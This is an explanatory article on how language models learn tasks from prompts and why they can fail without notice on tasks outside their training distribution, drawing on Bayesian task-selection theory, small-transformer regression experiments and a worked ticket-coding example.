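# In-context learning outside a language model's training distribution: why it can fail unseen, and what disclosure and testing can do

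## What is in-context learning, and when is a task outside a model's training distribution?

A language model is a computer program that takes text from a user, called the prompt, and produces words that are likely to follow it. It can do many tasks this way, because when a prompt describes a task or shows a few worked examples, the likely continuation is the answer. In-context learning means doing a task from examples, instructions or documents in the prompt, with no change to the model itself.

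According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in 2020 for a model's ability to draw on its training and work out a new task from the context alone. Much of the later research uses it only for learning from a handful of examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues for a wider meaning that also includes instructions, role play and continuing a number series. The wider meaning seems to fit chatbots better, since their users often type instructions or paste in documents without giving examples.

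### How developers train a model

A model contains billions of weights, numbers set during training that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights slightly in response to each error to improve the predictions. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but not yet at answering requests.

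The model then goes through further stages of training. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good replies, so that the model answers a question instead of following it with another one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others. The score may come from human raters' preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

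The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Developers release updates, but a user's prompt does not immediately change the weights, and the model loses whatever it picked up from the prompt once the prompt is gone.

### A prompt with six demonstrations

Suppose a company installs heat pumps and sorts its support tickets by a private code. An employee writes "Give each ticket its code" and pastes in the following:

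| Ticket | Code |
|---|---|
| The pump makes a grinding noise at night. | R2 |
| You charged me twice in March. | K7 |
| The app shows yesterday's temperature. | R2 |
| How do I change my password? | T1 |
| Please move my service visit to Friday. | K7 |
| The app closes when I open the settings. | T1 |
| The app says the tank is empty, but it is full. | ? |

The six tickets with codes are demonstrations, which are examples that pair an input with its answer. The seventh ticket is the query, the new case for the model to answer. Giving the model a few demonstrations is called few-shot prompting, and giving it none is called zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting would not work here because nobody outside the company knows what R2 stands for.

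Under the company's rule, R2 means a technician has to visit, K7 means the accounts office must issue a new invoice, and T1 means someone can settle the matter from a desk. A stale temperature gets R2 because it usually means a dead sensor, and a moved visit gets K7 because the company bills visits by date. The tank ticket also suggests a sensor problem, so its code is R2. Someone who sorted tickets by subject (hardware, administration or software) would give it T1, and that reading fits five of the six demonstrations, all except the stale temperature.

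### The training distribution

A model's training distribution is the mix of texts and tasks its developers trained it on in pretraining and all later stages, including how often each kind occurs. Most developers keep it secret. Even among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, few are open-data models, whose developers also publish the training data.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full data behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which gives an idea of what a training distribution looks like. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

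This mix is much narrower than the internet. The team cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by discarding spam, duplicates and everything that a classifier did not recognise as English. It then raised the share of science and software pages, because small trial models trained on more of them scored better on tests. It held back structured tasks, such as questions with their answers, for later stages of training. The main later stage is 100 billion tokens long, less than 2% of the size of pretraining. The team therefore largely decided which text the model was trained on and how often.

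A task is out of distribution when its inputs, or the rule that maps them to answers, were absent or very rare in the training data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) stresses that the term applies to tasks, not single samples. For example, a model may sort tickets well even if it has never seen a particular ticket.

### Unfamiliar inputs, rules and formats

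Statisticians describe such departures with p(x), the probability of each input x, and p(y|x), the probability of the answer y given that input. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls a change in p(x) covariate shift, a change in p(y|x) label shift, and a change in both full shift.

On the ticket desk, the inputs become unfamiliar if tickets arrive as raw fault logs from the pump or in a language that the training data barely contained, even if the rule stays the same. The tickets in the table are in everyday English, but their sorting rule is unfamiliar. Plenty of public text sorts complaints by subject, but presumably little of it sorts them by whether someone has to drive out to the house and files a postponed visit under invoices.

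The codes are a matter of format. If R2, K7 and T1 were just odd names for hardware, administration and software, the underlying task would be ordinary. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, build a theory on this distinction between an unfamiliar instruction and an unfamiliar task. They define an instruction as unfamiliar if training never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common. Their example is "please revert with the numbers", where a user of Indian English means "reply" but the model's coding data mostly use "revert" to mean "undo".

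For a task that training did cover, and a private label that the prompt uses consistently, they bound the model's error for large N by

β·e^(−αN) + ε,

where N is the number of demonstrations. The rate α depends on how clearly a demonstration separates the intended task from its closest rival. The odd label goes into β, a fixed cost that further demonstrations wear down, and ε is the gap between the real model and the idealised predictor of the theory. If every demonstration carries a different private label, the cost can grow along with the evidence, and more demonstrations may not help.

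That is fairly reassuring about format, but it assumes that ε is small and that in-context learning works by task selection, which means picking out a task already learned in training instead of learning a new one. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) report that, in practice, changing the separator, capitalization or spacing can change a model's performance considerably, and that the problem persists across model sizes and numbers of examples.

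### Two kinds of shift

All of these are forms of training-to-prompt shift, a difference between what the model was trained on and what the prompt requires it to do. There can also be a shift within the prompt, called demonstration-to-query shift, when the demonstrations differ from the queries that the model must then answer.

The company's private rule creates a training-to-prompt shift even if all seven tickets came in on the same morning. If the employee reuses the six demonstrations, all from private homes in winter, for tickets in July, when the company has begun to cool hotels and the tickets are about ice machines and conference rooms, that adds a demonstration-to-query shift. The employee could remove this second shift by using six July tickets as demonstrations instead, but the training-to-prompt shift would remain. A demonstration-to-query shift can also occur by itself, as when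 a model trained on many reviews of every kind gets demonstrations about films and queries about restaurants.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show in a very small model why it pays to keep the two apart. Their network has a single layer, and its task is to predict a number y that depends linearly on an input x, so that y = wᵀx for some hidden w that differs from prompt to prompt. If prompts are long, both in training and in use, its answer to a query is approximately

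ŷ = x_queryᵀ · Λ⁻¹ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the demonstrations).

The average summarizes the evidence in the prompt. Λ is the spread of the inputs during training, and the correction Λ⁻¹ is stored in the weights, so the prompt can't change it. If the inputs in the prompt have the same spread as in training, the average comes to Λw, the correction cancels Λ, and the answer is right. This works for any linear rule w, even one far from those in training. But if every input in the demonstrations is c times as large, the average grows by a factor of c² and the correction doesn't change. Doubling the inputs therefore makes every answer four times too large, however many correct demonstrations the user adds.

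Demonstration-to-query shift affects the same model differently. With many demonstrations it hardly matters, but with few, the model outputs zero for a query that points in a direction none of them covers. It would be rash to assume that this ranking holds for chatbots, and larger networks in the same study were less affected by the change in inputs. The shifts probably do need different remedies in chatbots too, since better demonstrations can close a gap within the prompt without closing the gap between the prompt and the training data.

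*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that varies the demonstrations while keeping the queries outside the training domains, though it uses series of measurements, not text. The model trained on every domain except climate and healthcare, then received queries from those two. It did best when the demonstrations also came from the unseen domains, and less well when they came from domains it had trained on.

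The two shifts are easy to confuse. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wrong labels in demonstrations as a stand-in for distance from the training data. A wrongly labelled demonstration is unlike most training text, but it also gives the model misleading evidence about how to answer the query, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

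### A matter of degree

With a small model, researchers can make sure that something was absent from training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typos. If a model trains only on these stories, its training data contains essentially no typos, and the researchers can then corrupt as many words as they like.

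Nobody can do the same for a model trained on much of the internet, because its training data contains something related to almost any task. Heat pumps, complaints and sorting schemes all appear there, but it is unclear how closely any example resembles the company's rule, or how often similar examples occur. Tong and colleagues define "unsupported" strictly as zero probability, but allow that a pairing can be so rare that the model never reliably learns it, which makes it unsupported in effect. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) treats distance from the training distribution as a scale, measured by the length of the numbers in an addition task. As the numbers grew longer, the lead of models with strong in-context learning over weaker ones narrowed. This is consistent with the paper's theory that even strong in-context learning cannot prevent worse performance once the shift is large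 enough. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can fall abruptly when the shift is severe, as with another language or highly specialised jargon.

Researchers can't measure the true frequencies, so they use proxies. One is perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts a text, which *Optimal Attention Temperature* uses on the hypothesis that poorly predicted text is unlike the training data. Another is the overlap between samples of text. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from a model's fine-tuning data with 1,000 from other users or later months, using a measure called MAUVE, on which values near 0 mean a large shift. Scores averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places, even though the latter were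 all in English. Many studies don't measure the shift at all, and Seegmiller and Preum criticize earlier work on robustness for assuming one.

Both proxies track wording, so for the ticket desk they would not show whether the rule behind the codes is unusual. The tickets would look like ordinary English, and the codes would look surprising whether the rule was strange or common.

### The risk in four claims

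Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list 18 challenges in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, the first of which is that in-context learning is a black box. They argue that developers cannot easily predict how a prompt will change a model's behaviour in use without knowing how in-context learning works. One gap they name is the effect of the pretraining data. Experiments had linked in-context learning to the diversity of training tasks and to other features of the data, but mostly in simple settings, and had not established which features of real text collections are responsible.

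For someone who just wants tickets sorted, this gap becomes a risk if four things hold.

1. How well in-context learning works on a task depends on the data the model was trained on.
2. Users cannot see those data.
3. They use the model on tasks far from the data anyway.
4. When accuracy drops as a result, they do not notice.

The risk arises only when all four conditions hold. If large models learn a new rule from a prompt about as well as they follow an old one, keeping the training data secret does the user little harm. Secrecy also matters little if errors are found early. A held-out test, which checks the model on labelled cases that the prompt did not show, would expose a drop in accuracy whatever the training data contained. Good calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, might also expose the problem, because a well-calibrated model would mark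 the tank ticket as doubtful. Without either safeguard, the employee sees T1 in the code column, which is a valid code and a sensible one for a complaint about an app, and no technician is sent.

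## Why does in-context learning depend on the training data?

The two main accounts of how in-context learning works both make it depend on the training data, but they disagree about tasks that were absent from training. On the first account, the model uses the demonstrations to identify which of its training tasks the prompt comes from, and then does that task. It needs more demonstrations for a rare task than for a common one, and it cannot do an absent task. On the second account, training builds a general learning procedure into the weights, which can fit new rules as well as old ones.

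### Choosing among known tasks

The first account comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Its example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Short biographies on the web often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word of such a page, a model has to infer what kind of page it is. The same ability lets it infer that the prompt is about nationalities, and GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

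In a formula, with a sum over all the tasks in the training data:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The first factor is how likely the answer would be if the prompt came from that task. The second is how likely it is that the prompt does come from it. The model's prediction is therefore an average of what each task would predict, weighted by how well the task fits the prompt. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

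p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

Here p(task) is the prior, roughly the task's share of the training data, and it is fixed once training ends. p(prompt | task) measures how well the task explains the demonstrations, and it changes with each one the user adds. After enough demonstrations, one task usually has nearly all the weight, which is what task selection means.

Prompts don't look like training documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the jump is improbable under every task and makes the right task harder to infer. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, as long as each demonstration provides more information about the right task than the jumps obscure. Longer demonstrations help because more of the prompt then looks like ordinary text. The proof assumes that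 the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the right task.

They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five tasks. Accuracy rose as they added demonstrations to the prompt, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new tasks. It also failed when all the training documents came from a single task, presumably because such training never requires the model to infer which task a document comes from.

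### A worked example

Suppose a user wants film reviews labelled A if they have an even number of words and B if they have an odd number. Reviews in the model's training data were far more often labelled by sentiment, with A for praise and B for complaints. The model's prior probability is 0.9 for the sentiment rule and one in a billion for the word-count rule. Under either rule, the model gives each label a 10% chance of being wrong. The two rules give the same label to half of all reviews.

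When the rules agree on a demonstration, both give its label a probability of 0.9, so it provides no evidence for one rule over the other. When they disagree, the word-count rule gives the label a probability of 0.9 and the sentiment rule gives it 0.1. This multiplies the odds in favour of the word-count rule by 9, which adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the log odds. The rules disagree on only half the demonstrations, so the average gain is about 1.1 per demonstration.

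The log odds start at ln(10⁻⁹ / 0.9) ≈ −20.6. Dividing 20.6 by 1.1 gives about 19, the number of demonstrations needed to make the right rule the more likely one.

| Demonstrations | Log odds of the word-count rule | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.6 | about one in a billion |
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.007% |
| 15 | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 19 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 23 | 4.7 | 99% |

Almost all of the visible change happens between 15 and 23 demonstrations. A user who tries five and then ten would see no improvement and might reasonably give up.

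If the prior is 10⁻³⁰ instead, the log odds start at −69 and the user needs about 63 demonstrations. The task is 10²¹ times rarer, but the number of demonstrations only slightly more than triples because it depends on the logarithm of the prior. If the prior is zero, it stays at zero however many demonstrations the user gives, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by the prior. The model then treats every review that contradicts the sentiment rule as a labelling error, and it stays 90% confident in its answers even though half of them are wrong.

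The choice of demonstrations also matters. If the user picks only reviews on which the two rules disagree, ten are enough to overcome the one-in-a-billion prior. On the heat-pump company's ticket desk, only the stale-temperature ticket distinguishes the private rule from sorting by subject. If the model assumes 10% noise, split evenly between the two wrong codes, that ticket favours the private rule by 0.9 to 0.05, a factor of 18. If sorting by subject started out more than 18 times as likely as the private rule, the model will still give the tank ticket the wrong code.

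The example compares only two rules, while a real model would have many others that might fit the labels better than sentiment does. It also fixes the noise at 10%, which is partly why the model stays overconfident. If the model could revise this figure, its confidence would fall towards 50%, because half the labels contradict the sentiment rule. Only measurements can show how well calibrated real models are.

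A third simplification is that every demonstration counts as much as the one before. In large models the evidence seems to grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model and puts the tipping point at

N* = (−b / g)^(1/(1−d)),

where b is the starting log odds, g is the gain from the evidence, and d is the discount on later demonstrations. With b = −20.6, g = 1.1 and no discount, this gives the 19 demonstrations above. With d = 0.5, a value picked only for illustration, it gives about 350.

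### Do large models follow Bayes' rule?

The evidence is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave large models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models often started from a poor prior but updated it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips in the prompt also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. This fits the worked example quite well, since the errors came mainly from the priors rather than the updating.

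Coin flips are a very simple task, though, and models have done worse on other tests. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a model invents results for some of the missing patients before predicting the next one. If the model is Bayesian, its predictions averaged over many sets of invented results should match the prediction it would make without them, because the invented results add no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violated this condition in some settings. Those models are now old, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, still find that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

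A model can violate the rule and still give mostly correct answers. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) enumerated 86 million short programs in a tiny programming language to compute exactly what a Bayesian predictor that favours short programs would conclude from each set of examples. Across 105 model configurations, the best answered 92% of queries correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact Bayesian answer than a baseline of random keystrokes. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the Bayesian answer. The models were not given a prior, so some of the gap may come from a different prior rather than faulty updating.

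It therefore seems safest to treat the formula as describing an ideal predictor that real models loosely resemble, and not to take the counts of 19 and 63 as forecasts for any chatbot. The more general point, that a model needs more evidence for a rule its training made unlikely, does not require exact Bayesian updating.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

The theorem of Xie and colleagues holds only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) gave the first guarantee for a finite number. They showed that the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially as the user demands lower error and more certainty. They also allowed for imperfect pretraining and a much wider range of training mixtures.

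Their guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Every task has a prior above some fixed positive floor.
- Any two tasks differ enough in the text they produce.
- The right answer is more probable than the alternatives by a clear margin.
- Texts on either side of a line break are nearly independent of each other.
- No character ever has a probability of zero.

The required number depends on the logarithm of the floor, much as in the worked example.

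One consequence is that the model still identifies the task when the demonstrations' labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can reveal it. A prompt full of film reviews suggests sentiment classification even if the labels are nonsense. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

The theorem doesn't cover the user who wants words counted, because the two rules are too similar. Both apply to the same reviews, so the inputs don't help tell them apart. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the theorem requires two tasks to differ by at least 3.3 units of log probability per demonstration, and these two differ by about 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the user may still succeed with enough demonstrations. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the pretraining data as an open question.

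### Which training data produce in-context learning?

Whether a model learns to use its prompt at all also depends on the training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed this in an early experiment at DeepMind, reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. A character always kept the same label or set of labels, so the model could either memorise the labels in its weights or look them up in the sequence. To test whether the model could look labels up, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters it had never seen in training.

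In-context learning appeared only if the data was bursty, meaning that items come in clusters, and had many rare classes. In a bursty sequence, the character to label had already appeared three times among the eight. The models improved as the number of classes, here characters, rose from 100 to 1,600. Natural language has both properties. For example, a surname may be very rare overall but appear ten times in one article. A model is slow to memorise such a name but can immediately look it up a few lines earlier. Giving each character several possible labels strengthened in-context learning further. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn in context when trained on the same data.

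Models that were better at in-context learning were usually worse at recalling the labels they had been trained on. Models had both abilities only when some characters were far more common than others, with a skew close to that of word frequencies in many natural languages.

Later work on real text suggests something similar. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that copy from earlier in the text. If "pump" followed "heat" before, these heads raise the probability of "pump" the next time "heat" appears. Many researchers think they underlie much of in-context learning, though others credit different parts of the network. Whether induction heads formed depended strongly on how often word pairs recurred and how reliably the second word followed the first. None formed when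 the model trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair.

Copying pairs of words probably explains only part of in-context learning. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that removing parallel structures (phrases in the same text that follow a similar pattern) from real pretraining data hurt in-context learning more than removing repeated word sequences did. This makes sense because a list of demonstrations is itself a parallel structure, but the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's chatbots.

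If rare items help, a developer might want as many rare tasks in the data as possible. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show why this can backfire. They consider heavy-tailed training distributions, in which unusual tasks are less rare than under a bell curve. For an ideal predictor with T examples in the prompt, they bound the error in identifying the task by an amount proportional to

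log(1 / prior of the task) / T,

plus smaller terms. Under a bell curve, this grows with the square of the task's distance from the typical training task. Under a heavy-tailed distribution it can grow only with the logarithm of the distance, so the model identifies unusual tasks from fewer examples. If the prior is zero, the error no longer shrinks to nothing.

However, heavy-tailed data are harder to learn from, because a limited sample of training tasks represents a long tail poorly. Performance on the training tasks is therefore a less reliable guide to performance on new ones. Experiments with linear regression matched this prediction. With unlimited training tasks, light tails worked best for queries close to the training tasks, and heavy tails worked best for queries further away. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks.

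Azizian and Hasan tested only numerical tasks, and their result on identifying tasks assumes that training reaches the ideal predictor. They suggest that the trade-off also applies to text, which seems plausible but is hard to check. If it does, ordinary decisions about training data affect which tasks a user can prompt for. For instance, when the Olmo 3 team raised the share of science and software pages, it presumably also raised the priors of the tasks on those pages and lowered the priors of other tasks.

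### A learning algorithm in the weights

The second account starts from the observation that a transformer can do statistics on its own prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that transformers can implement standard methods for fitting a line to data, including gradient descent, which improves the fit in small steps, and ridge regression, which computes the fit directly. Trained transformers also made nearly the same predictions as these methods. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives strong evidence that trained transformers carry out gradient descent, with each layer performing one step, though only for small transformers and simple regression problems.

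For example, suppose a model is trained only on the rules y = x, y = 2x and y = 3x, with little noise. It is then given the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10) and must predict y when x = 4. The correct answer is 20, from y = 5x. If the model selects among its training tasks, it picks the closest one, y = 3x, and predicts 12. More demonstrations of y = 5x only increase the weight it gives to y = 3x, because the other two rules fit even worse. If the model has learned to fit lines, it predicts a value close to 20.

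Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) bring the two accounts together in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They call the first kind of model a memorizing predictor and the second a generalizing predictor, and point out that both follow the Bayesian formula. The memorizing predictor sums over the tasks in the training data, while the generalizing predictor sums over the whole family those tasks came from, such as all straight lines. The two accounts therefore disagree about how wide the prior is. Even a generalizing predictor has limits, since one that fits straight lines can't be expected to do well on a curve. In their experiments, the same type of transformer could end up close to either predictor, depending on how many tasks it trained on and for how long.

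It is somewhat puzzling that models learn predictors that generalize, because if training rewards a model only for its predictions on the training tasks, the best strategy is to assume that every prompt comes from one of them. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, suggest that models generalize because they stop short of this optimum. They analysed a simpler kind of learner, a kernel machine, on linear regression with 16 training tasks. It first learns the average of the training tasks, then something close to the general method, and only with far more data does it memorize the individual tasks. Error on the training tasks falls throughout, while error on new tasks falls and later rises again. On this view, the general method is a rough version of the memorized one. Applying this to chatbots, whose training data contain vastly more than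 16 tasks, would be speculative, but the result does mean that a better fit to the training data need not make a model better at new tasks.

Researchers still disagree about whether pretrained large language models carry out anything like gradient descent on their prompts, as *From Words to Numbers* (2024) notes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds two components in large models, located in different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. One recognises which labels are possible, and the other connects the text of each demonstration to its label. On the ticket desk, the first would be enough to make the model reply with R2, K7 or T1 and never with "hardware", but the model needs the second to choose the right code. If only the first works, the replies have the right format but the wrong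 codes.

### Reaching beyond the training data

Tong and colleagues showed in October 2026 that demonstrations can make up for an unfamiliar instruction. Their theory also covers unfamiliar tasks. It follows the task-selection account, so it starts from the same obstacle as the worked example, a prior of zero.

The way around this is to split the task into steps that training did cover. Counting the words in a review, checking whether a number is even and replacing "even" with A are all ordinary tasks, even if nobody has ever combined them to label film reviews. For a plan with K steps and N demonstrations of each, Tong and colleagues bound the total error for large N by

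Σ (βₖ·e^(−αₖN) + εₖ), summed over the K steps.

Each term applies the earlier bound for a familiar task to a single step. The errors add up because one bad step can ruin the plan, so a plan with ten steps that each fail 2% of the time could fail up to 20% of the time.

The bound assumes that someone supplies a correct plan, that training covered every step, that the demonstrations show the intermediate results, and that the model sees only the material for the current step. Tong and colleagues tested plans for adding seven-digit numbers on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model that they had trained further on six-digit addition. One plan used only operations that the model had practised. Another required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with that plan than when asked for the answer directly.

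In the same theory, an important factor for tasks that are in the training data is how well the demonstrations rule out alternatives. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" fit only the second. In one experiment, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. They were right 16% and 20% of the time with eight ambiguous demonstrations, and 56% and 60% of the time with eight that pointed clearly to the intended rule. Better demonstrations helped far more than using the larger model, which had almost eight times as many parameters.

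The consistency of the demonstrations also mattered. The larger Qwen3 model's predictions stabilized with more demonstrations when every demonstration used a multiplication sign but gave the sum of the two numbers. The predictions remained erratic, even with many demonstrations, when the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction.

An employee on the ticket desk who knows the company's rule could use both ideas. They could write a prompt that tells the model to decide first whether someone has to visit the house, then whether the accounts office must issue a new invoice, and only then to give the code. But an employee who has only coded tickets can't write these steps, and the theory doesn't cover a model that has to discover them itself.

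## What do small models trained on known data do with an unfamiliar task?

Small models mostly treat an unfamiliar task as one of the kinds they were trained on. A model trained on enough different straight-line rules can infer a new one from demonstrations. If the new rule is a curve, the model tends to fit a straight line to it, however many demonstrations it gets.

Researchers have studied this question by training small transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers. They write the program that generates the sequences, so they know which rules the training data contain and how often each occurs. For simple rules, they can calculate the best possible answer to a prompt and so tell whether a model failed because the task was unfamiliar or only because the demonstrations didn't provide enough information to determine the answer.

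### Learning a new straight line

Most of these experiments use a set-up that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For linear rules it works as follows:

1. Pick a rule at random, in the form of 20 coefficients w. The answer to an input x, a list of 20 numbers, is y = wᵀx: multiply each number by its coefficient and add up the results.
2. Pick random inputs and calculate their answers.
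3. Show the model the pairs of inputs and answers one by one, and have it predict each answer from the pairs before it.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error, and start again with a new rule.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million linear rules, each with 20 coefficients, then froze the weights and tested it on new rules. They scaled the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Twenty demonstrations without noise are just enough to determine the 20 coefficients, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

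It could not have done this by choosing the closest rule from its training, because even the closest of the 32 million rules would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although the closest of its rules would leave an error of about 0.5.

The method also works for more complicated rules. One transformer was trained on random decision trees, which reach an answer through four yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 demonstrations of a new tree, its error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, the only part of the inputs these trees use. The transformer had the advantage of having been trained on trees of the same kind.

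To test the linear model under training-to-prompt shift, the team made either the coefficients or the inputs larger or smaller than in training. These are the errors after 40 demonstrations, compared with 0.0006 at the original scale:

| Multiplied by | Coefficients changed | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

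Changing the coefficients did little harm because the result is still a straight line. Changing the inputs exposed the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in their one-layer model, but it was much milder.

Demonstration-to-query shift was less of a problem. In one test, each of the 20 input numbers kept the same sign in all the demonstrations, while the query had a different pattern of signs. The error after 40 demonstrations rose to 0.004, about seven times the usual figure but still small. Like the one-layer model, the transformer output roughly zero for a query in a direction that no demonstration covered, which is the best guess without relevant evidence.

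Unfamiliar inputs can hurt performance much more than they did in these tests. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that is trained on one set of input features and then given another, while the rules stay linear. The model's error depends on how much the new features overlap with the old ones, and with no overlap it does no better than random guessing.

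### Choosing between known families

A training distribution usually contains more than one family of rules. A family is a set of rules of the same form, such as all straight lines or all waves. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers of the same size on mixtures of families.

In one mixture, half the linear rules used all 20 input numbers and half used only two. After 16 demonstrations, the model trained on this mixture did about as well on each kind of rule as a specialist trained only on that kind. Each specialist did poorly on the other's rules. The mixed model therefore needed almost no extra demonstrations to identify the kind of rule.

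The team then trained a model on straight lines and waves, each with a single input number, and it predicted both well. They also tested it on demonstrations from a weighted sum of the two, which looks like a wave running up a slope. Its predictions were reasonable when the line or the wave dominated, but when both mattered, they were erratic and did not follow from the demonstrations.

The model could also fail on rare members of a family it had trained on. The frequencies of the training waves averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately unusual frequencies but failed as they became extremely rare.

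### The best fit from a known family

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, looked more closely at what a model does when it fails. They trained transformers of the GPT-2 type, an early OpenAI design, on one of three families with 20 input numbers:

- Linear rules, y = wᵀx.
- Quadratic rules, y = wᵀx², which square every input number first.
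- Small neural networks, y = w₁ᵀ·ReLU(W₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

They tested each transformer on all three families. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model from the transformer's training family to the same demonstrations by gradient descent. On a familiar family, the transformer's error fell almost to zero. On an unfamiliar one, its error approached the ordinary model's as the number of demonstrations grew. For example, a transformer trained on straight lines did about as well on a curve as the best-fitting straight line.

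The best straight line can be useless. Suppose the rule is y = x², and the demonstrations are (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The best line through the origin has the slope

Σxy / Σx² = (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8) / 10 = 0.

A model that can only fit such lines answers 0 for x = 3, when the right answer is 9. More demonstrations don't help if the inputs are spread evenly around zero, because the positive and negative products cancel out.

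When the transformers trained on linear or quadratic rules faced an unfamiliar family, their error spiked at exactly 20 demonstrations. A rule with 20 coefficients can pass through any 20 points, but it often needs extreme coefficients if the points don't follow such a rule. Fitted linear models are known for this spike, which suggests that the transformers were fitting the same kind of model.

How much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar task depends on how well the functions it was trained on can approximate the new ones. A small network can reproduce a straight line exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on small networks could learn linear rules, with errors of 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 after 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations. A small network fitted to the same data had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. The transformer's main shortfall on this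 unfamiliar task was that it needed more demonstrations than least squares, which needs only 20.

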